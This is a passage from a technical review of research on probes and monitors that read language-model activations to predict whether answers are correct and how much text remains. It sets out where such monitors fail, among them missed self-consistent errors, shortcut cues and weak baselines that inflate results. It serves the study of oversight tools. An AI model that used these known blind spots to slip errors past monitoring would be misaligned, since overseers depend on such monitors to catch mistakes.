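On new topics, the monitors assign high scores to wrong answers that the network gives consistently, like the 100 that the monitor misses among the thousand questions in the first section. A natural interpretation is that the monitors use consistency as a shortcut here too.

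Yax and colleagues expected that a shortcut, if there was one, would fail on unfamiliar questions, and they found that accuracy tracking failed on them. Consistency tracking was less precise but worked across subjects. They compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because it relies on a property of the model's own state that exists for any question. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, which an outside observer could gain by watching the model succeed and fail on particular topics.

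They also argue that consistency may be the best a model can do. A model has access only to what it has learned, not to the truth, and it can give a false answer as consistently as a true one. They cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

The disagreement is partly about how to define "shortcut". By Geirhos and colleagues' definition, memorised accuracy is the shortcut because it is the cue that fails under harder conditions. Consistency also counts as a shortcut under the definition used for monitors in the first section. Under either definition, users can expect the monitor to miss errors that the model makes consistently on new topics. Whether better training could fix this remains an open question.

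The claim that consistency generalises has good support from the cross-dataset results, the order of learning, and Kossen and colleagues' linear probes, which read frozen models and covered free-form answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) similarly argues that there is robust evidence for usable confidence signals inside language models, but not for an internal "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones.

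Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found some evidence that monitors learn third-person knowledge. They compared two models, A and B, of equal size but trained on different data. When they fine-tuned each to predict A's successes on trivia, B did as well as A (both had an AUROC of 0.863). When they fine-tuned each to predict B's successes, B did slightly better than A (0.872 against 0.846). The monitors must therefore have learned mostly how hard the questions were, which any similar model could learn.

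The memory explanation fits the arithmetic results less well. A correlation of 0.99 means that the monitor for Qwen3.5-9B predicted the outcome of individual problems almost exactly. Yet the test problems are very similar. Each multiplies a number by a single digit, and about 90% of those numbers have five digits. The original model answered 45% of the problems correctly, and the fact that it often fails at this kind of problem would not be enough to predict which ones it gets wrong.

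The monitor may be working out the product itself. The copy trained on 108,000 arithmetic problems with labels that depend on which option is correct, so it may have become better at arithmetic than the original. It can no longer write answers, but it could still compute them internally. This would also explain why accuracy tracking almost vanished in the middle of the network, where the calculation might be unfinished. Training another probe to read the correct option from the copy's activations would test this. If the explanation is right, the monitor detects arithmetic errors because it is better at arithmetic than the primary, and we shouldn't expect the same result in medicine.

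The claim that firm errors may be undetectable from a model's internal states is the weakest part of the argument. When Tan and colleagues trained their probes for repeated errors on trivia and tested them on science questions, or the reverse, the AUROCs were still 0.69 to 0.79, so part of the signal beyond consistency carries over to another dataset.

Two differences between the studies may explain the conflicting results. Tan and colleagues' probes read the activations at the end of a finished answer, while Yax and colleagues' monitors had to predict before the model answered. It may be easier to recognise a mistake than to foresee it. The consistency rule was also useless on Tan and colleagues' training data, but it helped on Yax and colleagues' ordinary mixture of questions. Yax and colleagues could test this second explanation by training their monitors only on questions that the original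 model answers with high consistency, then testing them on a different subject.

A language model can also be confidently wrong without holding a false belief. *HACK* (2025) studies cases in which a model gives a wrong answer even though it has the knowledge needed for the right one. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. In such cases, a monitor could in principle find the correct information inside the model.

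Self-consistent errors also seem unlikely to go away as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A monitor that relies on consistency would therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors. But different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer every time on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B repeated that answer on only 9.6% of them. This is why a second model helps with detection, and it also suggests that most of these errors aren't falsehoods that every model learns from the same texts.

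Yax and colleagues asked only multiple-choice questions, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. The models were small by current standards and ran at 4-bit precision to fit on one graphics processor. The distance results depend on a single embedding model. We don't know whether the same split between accuracy and consistency would appear in a large reasoning model, where consistency would have to cover whole chains of reasoning as well as the chosen answer.

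### From delegating to stating confidence

If consistency is a general signal inside the model, training the model to use it in one task should help with another. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tests this on Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks, one in which the model states its confidence and another, the Delegate Game, in which it either answers a question itself or passes it on. The game comes from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) and is designed to discourage models from judging difficulty by surface features of the question.

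Fine-tuning on the game also improved stated confidence, even though the only training labels were "answer" and "delegate". After fine-tuning, a linear readout could recover more about the model's uncertainty from its activations while it was reporting confidence. Changing the activations along the relevant directions altered the stated confidence but left the accuracy of the answers largely intact, which suggests the model was using this information to report its confidence.

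The study scored the model's stated confidence against its uncertainty over the answer options when it answered the same question separately, a measure close to output consistency. The improvement therefore means that the model's reports matched its own uncertainty better. The scoring would still favour high confidence in a wrong answer that the model gave with little uncertainty. The result fits Yax and colleagues' view that consistency is what transfers, but it gives no evidence that the training helped the model notice such errors.

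A related study of a larger model, *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, looked for directions in the activations that correlate with uncertainty over answer options. It reports evidence that the model uses the same directions when it states its confidence and when it decides whether to delegate.

Training a model on one confidence task does not always improve its performance on another, though. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models either to give a numerical confidence for one question or to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Both tasks could draw on the same internal estimate, but training on one did not improve the other, and models got better at both only after training on both.

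Other work finds that confidence can affect what a model does without reliably indicating whether it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is true. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence expressing either confidence or doubt at the same point in a model's reasoning. Across 18 combinations of model and task, models delegated more often after doubt than after confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But a median of only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's ability on the problem, 2 points more than if the changes had fallen on problems at random.

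## Do correctness monitors read more than the output shows?

On new topics, the monitors trained by Yax and colleagues mostly tracked output consistency, which anyone running the model on multiple-choice questions can calculate from its output probabilities. If a monitor recovers nothing else, reading the activations adds little, though with free-form answers it may avoid the need to sample several of them. Comparing a monitor with surface baselines can show whether it does more, but many studies use only the output probabilities as a baseline and leave out the text of the question and answer. This can make the monitor look better than it is.

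### Controlling for output probability

Suppose that a probe's score $m$ correlates with correctness $y$, and that the model's output probability $c$ correlates with both. The partial correlation measures how much of the link between $m$ and $y$ remains without $c$. To calculate it, one predicts $m$ from $c$ and $y$ from $c$ by linear regression, subtracts the predictions and correlates the remainders. This comes to

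$$r_{my\cdot c} = \frac{r_{my} - r_{mc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

Suppose a probe's scores correlate at 0.5 with correctness and at 0.7 with output probability, and output probability correlates at 0.6 with correctness. A probe that only tracked output probability would be expected to correlate with correctness at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The partial correlation between the probe's scores and correctness, controlling for output probability, is (0.5 − 0.42) / 0.57, or about 0.14, so the probe adds little information beyond output probability.

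The regression removes only a straight-line relationship. If accuracy jumps at some level of output probability, the remainders still contain information about output probability, which is then counted as the probe's contribution. The highest probability is also only one number from a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens, so a probe may appear to add information when it has only picked up the probability of the second most likely token. A stricter control trains a second predictor on the whole output distribution and subtracts its predictions instead.

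The test recommended in the first section, adding the activations to a surface baseline, can also go wrong. Earlier versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compressed 24,576 activations together with a few visible features before fitting the combined probe. On one set of questions, the visible features kept only 0.011% of the weight. The combined probe therefore relied almost entirely on activations, and its lead over the baseline did not measure what activations add to the visible features. The current version compresses only the activations and adds the visible features afterwards.

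Some papers instead count the errors that the monitor catches and output confidence misses. That count needs a baseline too, because even a random alarm will catch some of them. In the thousand questions of the first section, flagging the 200 wavering answers catches 120 of the 220 errors. Flagging 200 of the thousand answers at random would catch about 20 of the remaining 100 errors, so only catches beyond those 20 count as evidence.

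A quantity from deep inside a network can also be the output probability in another form. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* gives an example from predictive coding networks, the image classifiers described earlier whose layers predict one another. The energy of such a network is the sum of the prediction errors at every layer plus a penalty at the output. The probe fixes the output to each class in turn, lets the network settle and records the energy. It measures confidence as the gap between the two lowest energies. This gap seems to draw on much more than the output does, since every layer contributes to the energy.

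But the internal values hardly move while the network settles. The paper derives that, approximately,

$$M(x) \approx \log p_1 - \log p_2 + R(x)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the ordinary output probabilities of the two leading classes and $R$ is what the layers contribute. Nothing in training ties $R$ to correctness, so it should act mostly as noise. In all six conditions tested on CIFAR-10, the energy gap separated right from wrong answers less well than the output probability of the same network. With longer training the difference moved between 0.066 and 0.155 AUROC and did not close.

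The experiment is small, with one random seed and 1,280 test images, and the derivation depends on features of this type of network. The result doesn't apply directly to a probe trained on correctness labels, which can learn to ignore a noisy term like $R$. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a signal is new just because it came from many layers.

### Reading before the answer

A monitor that reads the activations before the model answers can't simply check the answer. The earliest useful place to read them is the end of the question, where Cencerrado and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the coming answer would be right (*No Answer Needed*, September 2025). *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports that these question-only probes beat chance on trivia-style questions but struggled with mathematical reasoning. A plausible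 explanation is that a model either has a fact stored or doesn't when it reads the question, whereas the result of a long calculation also depends on steps it hasn't taken yet.

David therefore probed the model a few tokens into its reasoning. He gave Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, 1,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. He repeated the test with a Llama model of the same size. A linear probe on the activations of the first four reasoning tokens predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that used the spread of the next-token probabilities and the length of the text so far stayed well below this, reaching only 0.59 after eight tokens.

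Four tokens are too few for any mathematics, so the probe must rely largely on the question. The paper has no baseline that uses only the question, but its accuracy figures allow a rough one. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the problems in the easy half and 32.1% of those in the hard half. A monitor that gave every easy problem one score and every hard problem a lower one would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. Both are well above chance, but each half still contains two levels of difficulty and several branches of mathematics, so even these scores may reflect how hard the problem is.

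*Operational Proto-Introspection* tests this more thoroughly. Its primary, Ouro-RLTT, is a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The main task is a set of synthetic logic questions in which the model must use a few facts and if-then rules to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe read everything up to the model's final answer line. In 56% of the responses with a readable result, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in its reasoning, so the probe may have been checking an answer rather than forecasting one. In the new version, the probe reads only the first 48 tokens, and the experiment excludes responses in which a detector finds the answer already stated by then.

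That left 412 test answers, of which 45 were wrong. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758. A baseline that used the average and lowest log-probability of the same 48 tokens had an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance. The probe clearly did better, but with so few errors the size of its lead is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.37).

Classifiers that read the visible text did better than the log-probabilities. A simple one based on word frequencies reached 0.641 from the question and the same 48 tokens. DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.770, level with the probe. Qwen2.5-1.5B, also fine-tuned, reached only 0.552. If Qwen had been the only text classifier tested, the activations would have seemed to hold far more information than the text. A weak text baseline therefore shows only that a particular classifier failed to find the information in the text.

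Question difficulty also predicts correctness here. The number of reasoning steps a question needs and the length of the prompt together predicted it with an AUROC of 0.686. Adding these two features to the log-probabilities cut the activations' lead from 0.243 to 0.073, with an interval that includes zero, although the method of combining the features changed at the same time. A planned repeat of this check on 1,164 further questions, with more question features in the baseline, gave the increase of about 0.05 reported in the first section.

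At the last token of the prompt, the model has read the whole question but written nothing, so its activations there could already represent the question's difficulty. Adding those activations to the baseline raised its score from 0.681 to 0.709, and the first 48 tokens of reasoning still added 0.049, this time with an interval just above zero. On these logic questions, as in the work on mathematics, the prompt alone is therefore a limited guide to correctness, and a monitor can read a little more once the model starts to reason.

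### Two answers to the same question

Adding difficulty to the baseline only works as well as the measure of difficulty. Proof depth and prompt length leave out whatever else makes a question hard for this particular model. Comparing two answers to the same question avoids the problem, because everything about the question is then identical. Write the monitor's score as a part that depends only on the question $q$ and a part that also depends on the answer $a$:

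$$m(q,a) = f(q) + g(q,a)$$

For a right answer $a_1$ and a wrong answer $a_2$ to the same question, the difference in scores is $g(q,a_1) - g(q,a_2)$, because the first part depends only on the question and cancels out. A monitor that had learned only which questions are hard would give both answers the same score, so it would get exactly 50% on this comparison.

The test answers to the second set of logic questions included 73 such pairs. The Ouro probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline of log-probabilities and question features. On the earlier set of questions, the probe scored the right answer higher in 68% of 209 pairs. This is good evidence that the probe detects something about the particular attempt.

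What it detects may be fairly mundane. In 78% of all 237 pairs from the second set, the wrong answer was the one in which the model stated its conclusion sooner. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the rest. The study suggests that the model is hurrying towards a wrong answer, and that signs of this are present in the first 48 tokens. A monitor of that kind could be useful, but it would have trouble with a wrong answer that the model reached slowly. (These timing checks came after the main result and were not planned in advance.)

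The signs of hurry also appear in the text. The word-frequency classifier, given the same 48 tokens, chose correctly in 75% of the 73 pairs, and DeBERTa in 72%. On the first set of questions, however, the probe beat DeBERTa within questions when every answer was scored, so results on the two sets conflict about whether a probe on activations outperforms a strong text classifier.

The result has not carried over to other settings so far. The probe chose the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and in 57% of 102 pairs on another version of the model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Both intervals include 50%. The second test was a poor one because the model used many of its first tokens to make up extra answer options. Still, as with Kazei's probes, a good result on one model is weak grounds for expecting a good result on another.

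The same-question comparison only works on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Of the thousand questions, it excludes the 800 with firm answers, including the 100 firm errors that a consistency monitor misses. A probe could pass this test perfectly and still be unable to detect any of those errors. Tan and colleagues' test on repeated errors covers exactly the cases that this one excludes, but it has to compare different questions, so differences in difficulty can affect the result again.

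When several complete answers to a question are available, their agreement is a strong predictor of correctness. In the Ouro study, the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included this agreement. The probe's practical advantage would have to be that it needs only the beginning of one attempt.

### Reading after the answer

A monitor has more information once the answer is finished. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built a monitor called Gnosis that reads the whole response. It has about 5 million parameters and leaves the network it monitors frozen.

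Gnosis takes as input the last layer's activations at every token and the attention maps from every attention head in each layer. An attention map records how much each token draws on every earlier one. Both inputs grow with the length of the text, so Gnosis first shrinks them to a fixed size, for example 192 positions for the activations and a 256 by 256 grid for each map. Separate small networks summarise the two inputs, and a final layer combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is correct. Because the shrunken inputs have a fixed size, the running time doesn't depend on the length of the response. Gnosis took 25 milliseconds at a maximum length of 24,000 tokens, compared with 2,465 milliseconds for a reward model (a language model trained to score responses) with 8 billion parameters.

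The table gives AUROCs for answers by Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest primary they tested.

| Questions | Output entropy | Probe on one token | 8B reward model | Gnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Trivia | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Output entropy is the spread of the output probabilities, averaged over the response. Gnosis beats it clearly on all three kinds of question. The ordinary probe, which reads a single token, does worse than output entropy on academic subjects. So a simple probe may do poorly only because it reads one token.

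These comparisons show that activations and attention contain more information than a simple summary of the output probabilities, but they do not settle whether Gnosis has more information than a reader of the text. The fine-tuned DeBERTa in the Ouro study learned from the same labels as the probe, whereas the reward models here learned from preferences between responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other outside judge, had no training on this task. Gemini still did better than Gnosis on mathematics answers by gpt-oss-20b, with 0.92 against 0.85. All the AUROCs also pool different questions. The mathematics set mixes competitions of unequal difficulty, so a monitor could improve its score by recognising which questions are hard.

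Another result in the same paper hints that much of the information isn't private to the primary. Ghasemabadi and Niu used the Gnosis trained on Qwen3-1.7B to judge answers by Qwen3-8B. Its AUROCs on the three kinds of question were 0.97, 0.84 and 0.83, almost the same as the 0.97, 0.86 and 0.83 of a Gnosis trained on the larger model itself. The two models' activations differ in size, so presumably the small model processed the large model's text and Gnosis read the small model's activations. If so, the text of the answer was enough, as long as a language model processed it. This agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that one model can learn to predict another's successes almost as well as its own.

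Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, focused on the line break just after the answer, the token at which the model has processed the question and its complete answer. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer. They then showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and let it answer again. A linear probe read the activations at the line break. These activations cannot depend on the request to check the answer, which comes later in the text.

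The probe predicted the model's yes-or-no verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The best baseline, which combined output probability, stated confidence and whether the answer was correct, had 0.908. The difference was much larger among wrong answers, at 0.958 against 0.715. Output probability alone was no better than chance there (0.481). So the activations contain a good deal of information about the model's coming verdict that its stated confidence leaves out.

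But the verdict is a different label from correctness. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and also 68% of its wrong ones. A monitor that predicted every verdict, and used it as a plain yes or no, would therefore miss 68% of the errors. Its AUROC for correctness would be 0.65, the average of 98% and 32%, which is lower than the 0.76 from the model's output probability and the 0.74 from its stated confidence. A monitor can therefore score 0.986 at predicting the model's verdicts and still be a mediocre error detector.

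The experiment's other result does use an answer key. For wrong answers that the model later changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.614. The behavioural baseline scored 0.475, no better than guessing. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations encode whether the model has the knowledge to correct itself. The effect is small, and question difficulty could explain some of it, since a model is presumably more likely to correct itself on easier questions. Their control probe doesn't test this explanation because it read the third token of the question, before the model had processed most of it. A probe at the end of the question would be a better control.

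There is also some causal evidence. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer inside the model, restoring the activations at the line break restored its ability to detect errors. This makes it likely that the model uses what the probe reads, though it doesn't make the model's judgement any more accurate. Most correctness probes lack such evidence. The main findings also held in a smaller Qwen model and on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

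### Errors in the labels

Suppose the grader that supplies the correctness labels marks a share $\alpha$ of right answers as wrong and a share $\beta$ of wrong answers as right, whatever the activations $h$. If $\tilde{y}$ is the grader's label, the ideal monitor learns

$$E[\tilde{y}\mid h] = \beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,E[y\mid h]$$

As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, this puts the answers in the same order as the true probabilities. Random grading errors therefore change the monitor's scores but not its ideal ranking. They also make that ranking harder to learn from limited data.

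Grading errors also lower the monitor's test score. Of the thousand questions, 780 have right answers. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of these, 39 right answers are labelled wrong along with the 220 that really are. Against these labels, a monitor that perfectly told right answers from wrong ones would have an AUROC of only about 0.92. The score drops further when wrong answers are rarer. If 940 answers were right and 60 wrong, the same 5% error rate would mislabel 47 right answers, and the perfect monitor would score 0.78.

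But grading errors are seldom random. If the grader often misgrades answers in an unusual format, the format predicts the label, and a monitor can learn it as a shortcut. This raises the monitor's measured score, because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

Length limits cause a similar problem. When the Ouro study capped GSM8K solutions at 224 tokens, 60.6% counted as correct. With a cap of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions with a readable answer were correct. Many of the earlier "errors" were solutions the model hadn't finished. David capped solutions at 512 tokens, and 566 of his 1,500 reached that limit. If most of those counted as wrong, his probe was partly predicting whether the model would finish within the limit.

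Even the choice between two reasonable grading rules can change a conclusion. Ouro often continues to write after it has answered, and sometimes gives another answer. The study's original labels used the last answer, and DeBERTa's AUROC of 0.770 on the first set of logic questions is based on them. When the study relabelled each response by its first answer, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe had 0.777. On that set, whether the activations beat the best text reader depends on which answer the grader looks at. (The second set used first answers throughout, and there the two were about level.)

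Even with accurate grading, the label would still combine different kinds of failure. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* separates them for two Qwen3 models working on hard mathematics problems. The researchers restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution and counted how often it reached the right answer. On some problems, the model succeeded at most 10% of the time from any restart point. In other solutions, it had a chance until a particular step, after which it almost never recovered. The rest were near misses, in which the model could still have succeeded from every point tested.

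A probe trained on final correctness had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, only slightly better than the 0.77 and 0.78 of a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe for the larger model classified 47% of the near misses as correct, compared with 81% of the solutions in which one step had ruined the model's chances and about the same share of the hopeless ones. Correcting the grading errors did not change the order of these rates.

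The probe is therefore best at finding the errors that another attempt might fix anyway. This resembles the problem with self-consistent errors, although a model that keeps failing a problem doesn't necessarily give the same wrong answer each time. The activations don't fully explain this tendency, because a second probe on the same activations, trained partly on the success rates of the restarts, had the opposite one. The first probe gave a higher score to a solution ruined by one step than to a near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

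## Latency: predicting how much the model has left to write

Length labels avoid the grading errors that affect correctness labels. If an output has $T$ tokens in total, the number still to come after token $t$ is

$$r_t = T - t$$

A program can compute this label by counting, without an answer key, and an answer of 300 tokens supplies 300 labels.

Companies that run language models can use predictions of output length to schedule requests. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* that a processor handles requests in batches and pads the shorter outputs to match the longest. Given the lengths in advance, a scheduler could group requests with similar output lengths and waste less computation. People who want to oversee a model hope that length will also indicate how hard a problem is, how much work the model is doing, or whether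 it has already settled on an answer.

The number of tokens left, the fraction of the solution written, and whether the answer has settled are different things. Suppose a model settles on its answer at token 150 of a 400-token solution. At token 200, it has 200 tokens left and is 50% of the way through. In a second solution, of 2,000 tokens, the answer changes for the last time at token 1,900. At token 1,800, the model again has 200 tokens left, but it is 90% of the way through and has not yet settled on its answer. A perfect monitor of tokens left would give the same output in both cases.

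Length is also a doubtful measure of effort. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* proposes measuring effort by how many layers the network needs before its prediction of a token stops changing.

### Four predictions for one solution

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested whether a linear probe can predict $r_t$. They work at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. Their main experiments used seven datasets and three frozen language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In two datasets, the model only had to count up or down, so the prompt fixed the length of the output. The other five contained ordinary questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

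Two probes are trained on activations from all layers. The prompt-end probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict the total length $T$. The per-token probe uses the activations at each output token to predict $r_t$.

A per-token probe can look good simply because every token written leaves one fewer to write. Merzouk and colleagues therefore compared it with a countdown, which takes the prompt-end probe's estimate and subtracts one per token, stopping at zero. If the estimate is 200 tokens and the solution takes 240, the countdown is 40 too low for the first 200 tokens. The per-token probe beats the countdown only if it corrects such mistakes along the way. The simplest baseline always predicts the median of the test labels.

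The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Predictor | Before writing | While writing |
|---|---|---|
| Constant median | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Text features of the question | 50.5 | – |
| Prompt-end probe, then countdown | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Per-token probe | – | 36.6 |

The per-token probe beat the constant median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13, came within a token of it in two and lost to it in five. Three of the five losses were on the datasets with ordinary questions, where mid-solution activations ought to help most.

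The countdown has an advantage because it receives the exact position $t$, which the probe has to recover from the activations. The probe could therefore do worse than the countdown even if the activations contain information that the countdown lacks. Giving the per-token probe the countdown's prediction as an extra input would test more directly whether the activations add anything.

### Where the gain comes from

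The text features in the table are the question's length and the words in it. They reduce the error by 8.2 tokens, half of the prompt-end probe's 16.4. So about half of the probe's gain could come from information that these simple features also capture, and a stronger text model might account for more of it.

The per-token probe had no comparable baseline that read the text of the solution so far. A phrase such as "so the answer is" shows that the end is near, and a small text model could learn to use it. Merzouk and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-4B, a probe on the embedding layer, which represents only the current token, did much worse than one on all layers. The current token alone therefore can't explain the full probe's performance, but the text before it still might.

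In a more informative test, Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the labels among the tokens of each solution and retrained the probe. The shuffled labels still reflect whether a solution is long or short, but not a token's position in it. The retrained probe had an error of 67.6, barely better than always predicting the median, while the normal probe from the same run had an error of 34.5. Most of the per-token probe's advantage therefore comes from information about how far along the solution is.

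### One prompt, many lengths

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its output probabilities, so the same question can produce solutions of different lengths. A monitor that reads only the prompt must give a single prediction for all of them. Its smallest possible average error is

$$E\,\bigl|\,T - \text{median}(T \mid \text{prompt})\,\bigr|$$

To estimate this limit, Merzouk and colleagues had Llama solve every GSM8K test question ten more times. Each solution's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average, and from the median of all ten by 30.0. The true limit lies between these figures. Most of the prompt-end probe's error of 42.3 tokens therefore comes from randomness that can't be predicted from the prompt. If the limit is taken as 34.8, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over the constant median, and the text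 features achieved 34%.

Other work finds a similar spread. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) generated 16 responses per prompt with two models on four kinds of task. The typical deviation from the median was between 16 and 43 tokens, and for six example prompts the longest response was two to four times the median length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports a similar long tail from 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts.

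So a single count, though exact, is a noisy label for a prompt. The tail also makes the choice of loss matter. Merzouk and colleagues trained their probes with squared loss, which steers predictions towards the mean length, and a few very long outputs can pull the mean well above the median. They scored the probes on absolute error, which the median minimises, so training with a different loss might have given slightly better results.

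Wang and colleagues used the median of several responses as the training label. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this gave an average error of 60.7 tokens, compared with 64.2 for the best earlier method. Training the monitor to predict the whole distribution of lengths reduced the error to 56.8. (They scored predictions against the median of 16 responses, which removes much of the randomness from the test, so these errors aren't comparable with those of Merzouk and colleagues.)

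Xie and colleagues' method did badly in the same comparison, with an error of 113.2, although it had beaten a version of that best earlier method on their own benchmark. Length predictors may rank differently on different sets of prompts.

### Outputs that never finish

Merzouk and colleagues stopped every output at 1,024 tokens. If the model hadn't finished by then, $T$ was unknown, so they excluded the output from both training and testing. For Llama, this removed less than 1% of the GSM8K solutions, about 15% of the solutions to the harder MATH problems, and 31% to 37.5% of the long reasoning traces in the OpenThoughts dataset.

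They excluded these outputs because recording them as 1,024 tokens long would teach the probe to underestimate. But exclusion has a bias of its own:

$$E[T \mid h,\ T \le 1024] \;\le\; E[T \mid h]$$

Suppose that eight in ten outputs for a prompt take 500 tokens and the rest take 3,000, so the average is 1,000. Recording the long ones as 1,024 gives an average label of about 605, and excluding them gives 500. Excluding them makes the probe right about outputs that finish within the limit, which is all Merzouk and colleagues claim for it, but less accurate for outputs in general than recording them as 1,024 would.

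The test cannot reveal this bias because it excludes the same outputs. Those outputs may matter most for oversight, since an operator would especially want a warning when a model is going to write far more than expected. Statisticians face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a survival study, and their methods can use a label such as "at least 1,024".

### From one dataset to another

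Merzouk and colleagues also trained the per-token probe on one dataset and tested it on others. They counted a transfer as successful if the probe had a lower error than always predicting the new dataset's median. Probes trained on ordinary questions succeeded in 29 of 44 cases, and probes trained on the counting tasks succeeded in 2 of 28. In both of those 2 cases, the probe was trained on counting up and tested on counting down.

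The counting probes are a clear case of aliasing. When a model counts down to zero, the number it has just written determines how many tokens are left, so a probe can get the right answer by reading that number. When the model counts up, the same rule gives a small prediction near the start and a large one near the end. Llama's results fit this explanation. The probe trained on counting down had an error of 4 tokens on its own task and 184 on counting up, where always predicting the median gave an error of 118.

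The 29 successes are better evidence, but the five ordinary datasets have a lot in common. Their system prompts all told the model to solve problems step by step, even for trivia. Only 2 of the 6 attempts with GSM8K as the target succeeded.

The failures are also ambiguous. A probe trained on long solutions might track progress through a short one perfectly but overestimate the remaining length by 100 tokens throughout. Judged by average error, this probe fails, although subtracting a constant would fix it. Reporting the correlation between predicted and actual lengths too would distinguish a probe with the wrong offset from one whose direction is useless.

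### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" and then reconsider what they just wrote. The per-token probe can respond to this, unlike a countdown. Llama never wrote "Wait" in its GSM8K test solutions, so Merzouk and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times across 45 of its 1,287 solutions. The predicted remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 at these tokens. It fell by 0.7 at comparison tokens taken from similar positions in other solutions with similar overall prediction errors.

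The activations at "Wait" may encode that more work is coming, or the probe may simply have a large weight on the word itself. The activations include the identity of the current token, and in training "Wait" tends to come with a lot of text still to follow, so the probe could learn to add a fixed amount whenever the word appears. The comparison tokens were other words, so they can't rule out this second explanation, as Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge.

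In the printed example, the prediction jumps from 71 to 277 at "Wait" and is still above 190 several tokens later. If the probe responded only to the current token, the prediction would not stay that high, although later activations can also carry information about a recent "Wait". The true number of tokens remaining at that point was 802. Nearly all the jumps were in the solutions with the largest prediction errors, so the predictions moved in the right direction but usually started from a very poor estimate.

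The difference matters because Merzouk and colleagues hope to use the probe to detect decorative reasoning, text that looks like reconsideration but changes nothing. They suggest that a "Wait" without a rise in the predicted length would be a sign of it. If the rise comes from the word itself, a decorative "Wait" would produce it too. One could test this by checking, across many uses of "Wait", whether larger jumps come before longer continuations.

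### Steering and planning

A probe can find information that the primary network never uses. To see whether the probe's direction affects length, Merzouk and colleagues added a multiple of its weight vector to Llama's activations at one layer, at every token:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

At layer 24, raising $\alpha$ from −8 to +8 lengthened the average GSM8K solution from 155 to 283 tokens, with an increase at every step. Without steering, the average was 227 tokens.

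Merzouk and colleagues chose this layer and range after trying three layers. A small positive $\alpha$ made solutions shorter at layer 8, but the same $\alpha$ at layer 16 made 67% of them reach the 1,024-token limit.

The researchers didn't measure whether the steered solutions were still correct. They measured how predictable the text was to the unsteered model, which is a weak check on quality. At the strongest positive setting for layer 8, every solution ran to the length limit, yet the text was almost as predictable as normal. It may have been repetitive, since repetition is easy to predict.

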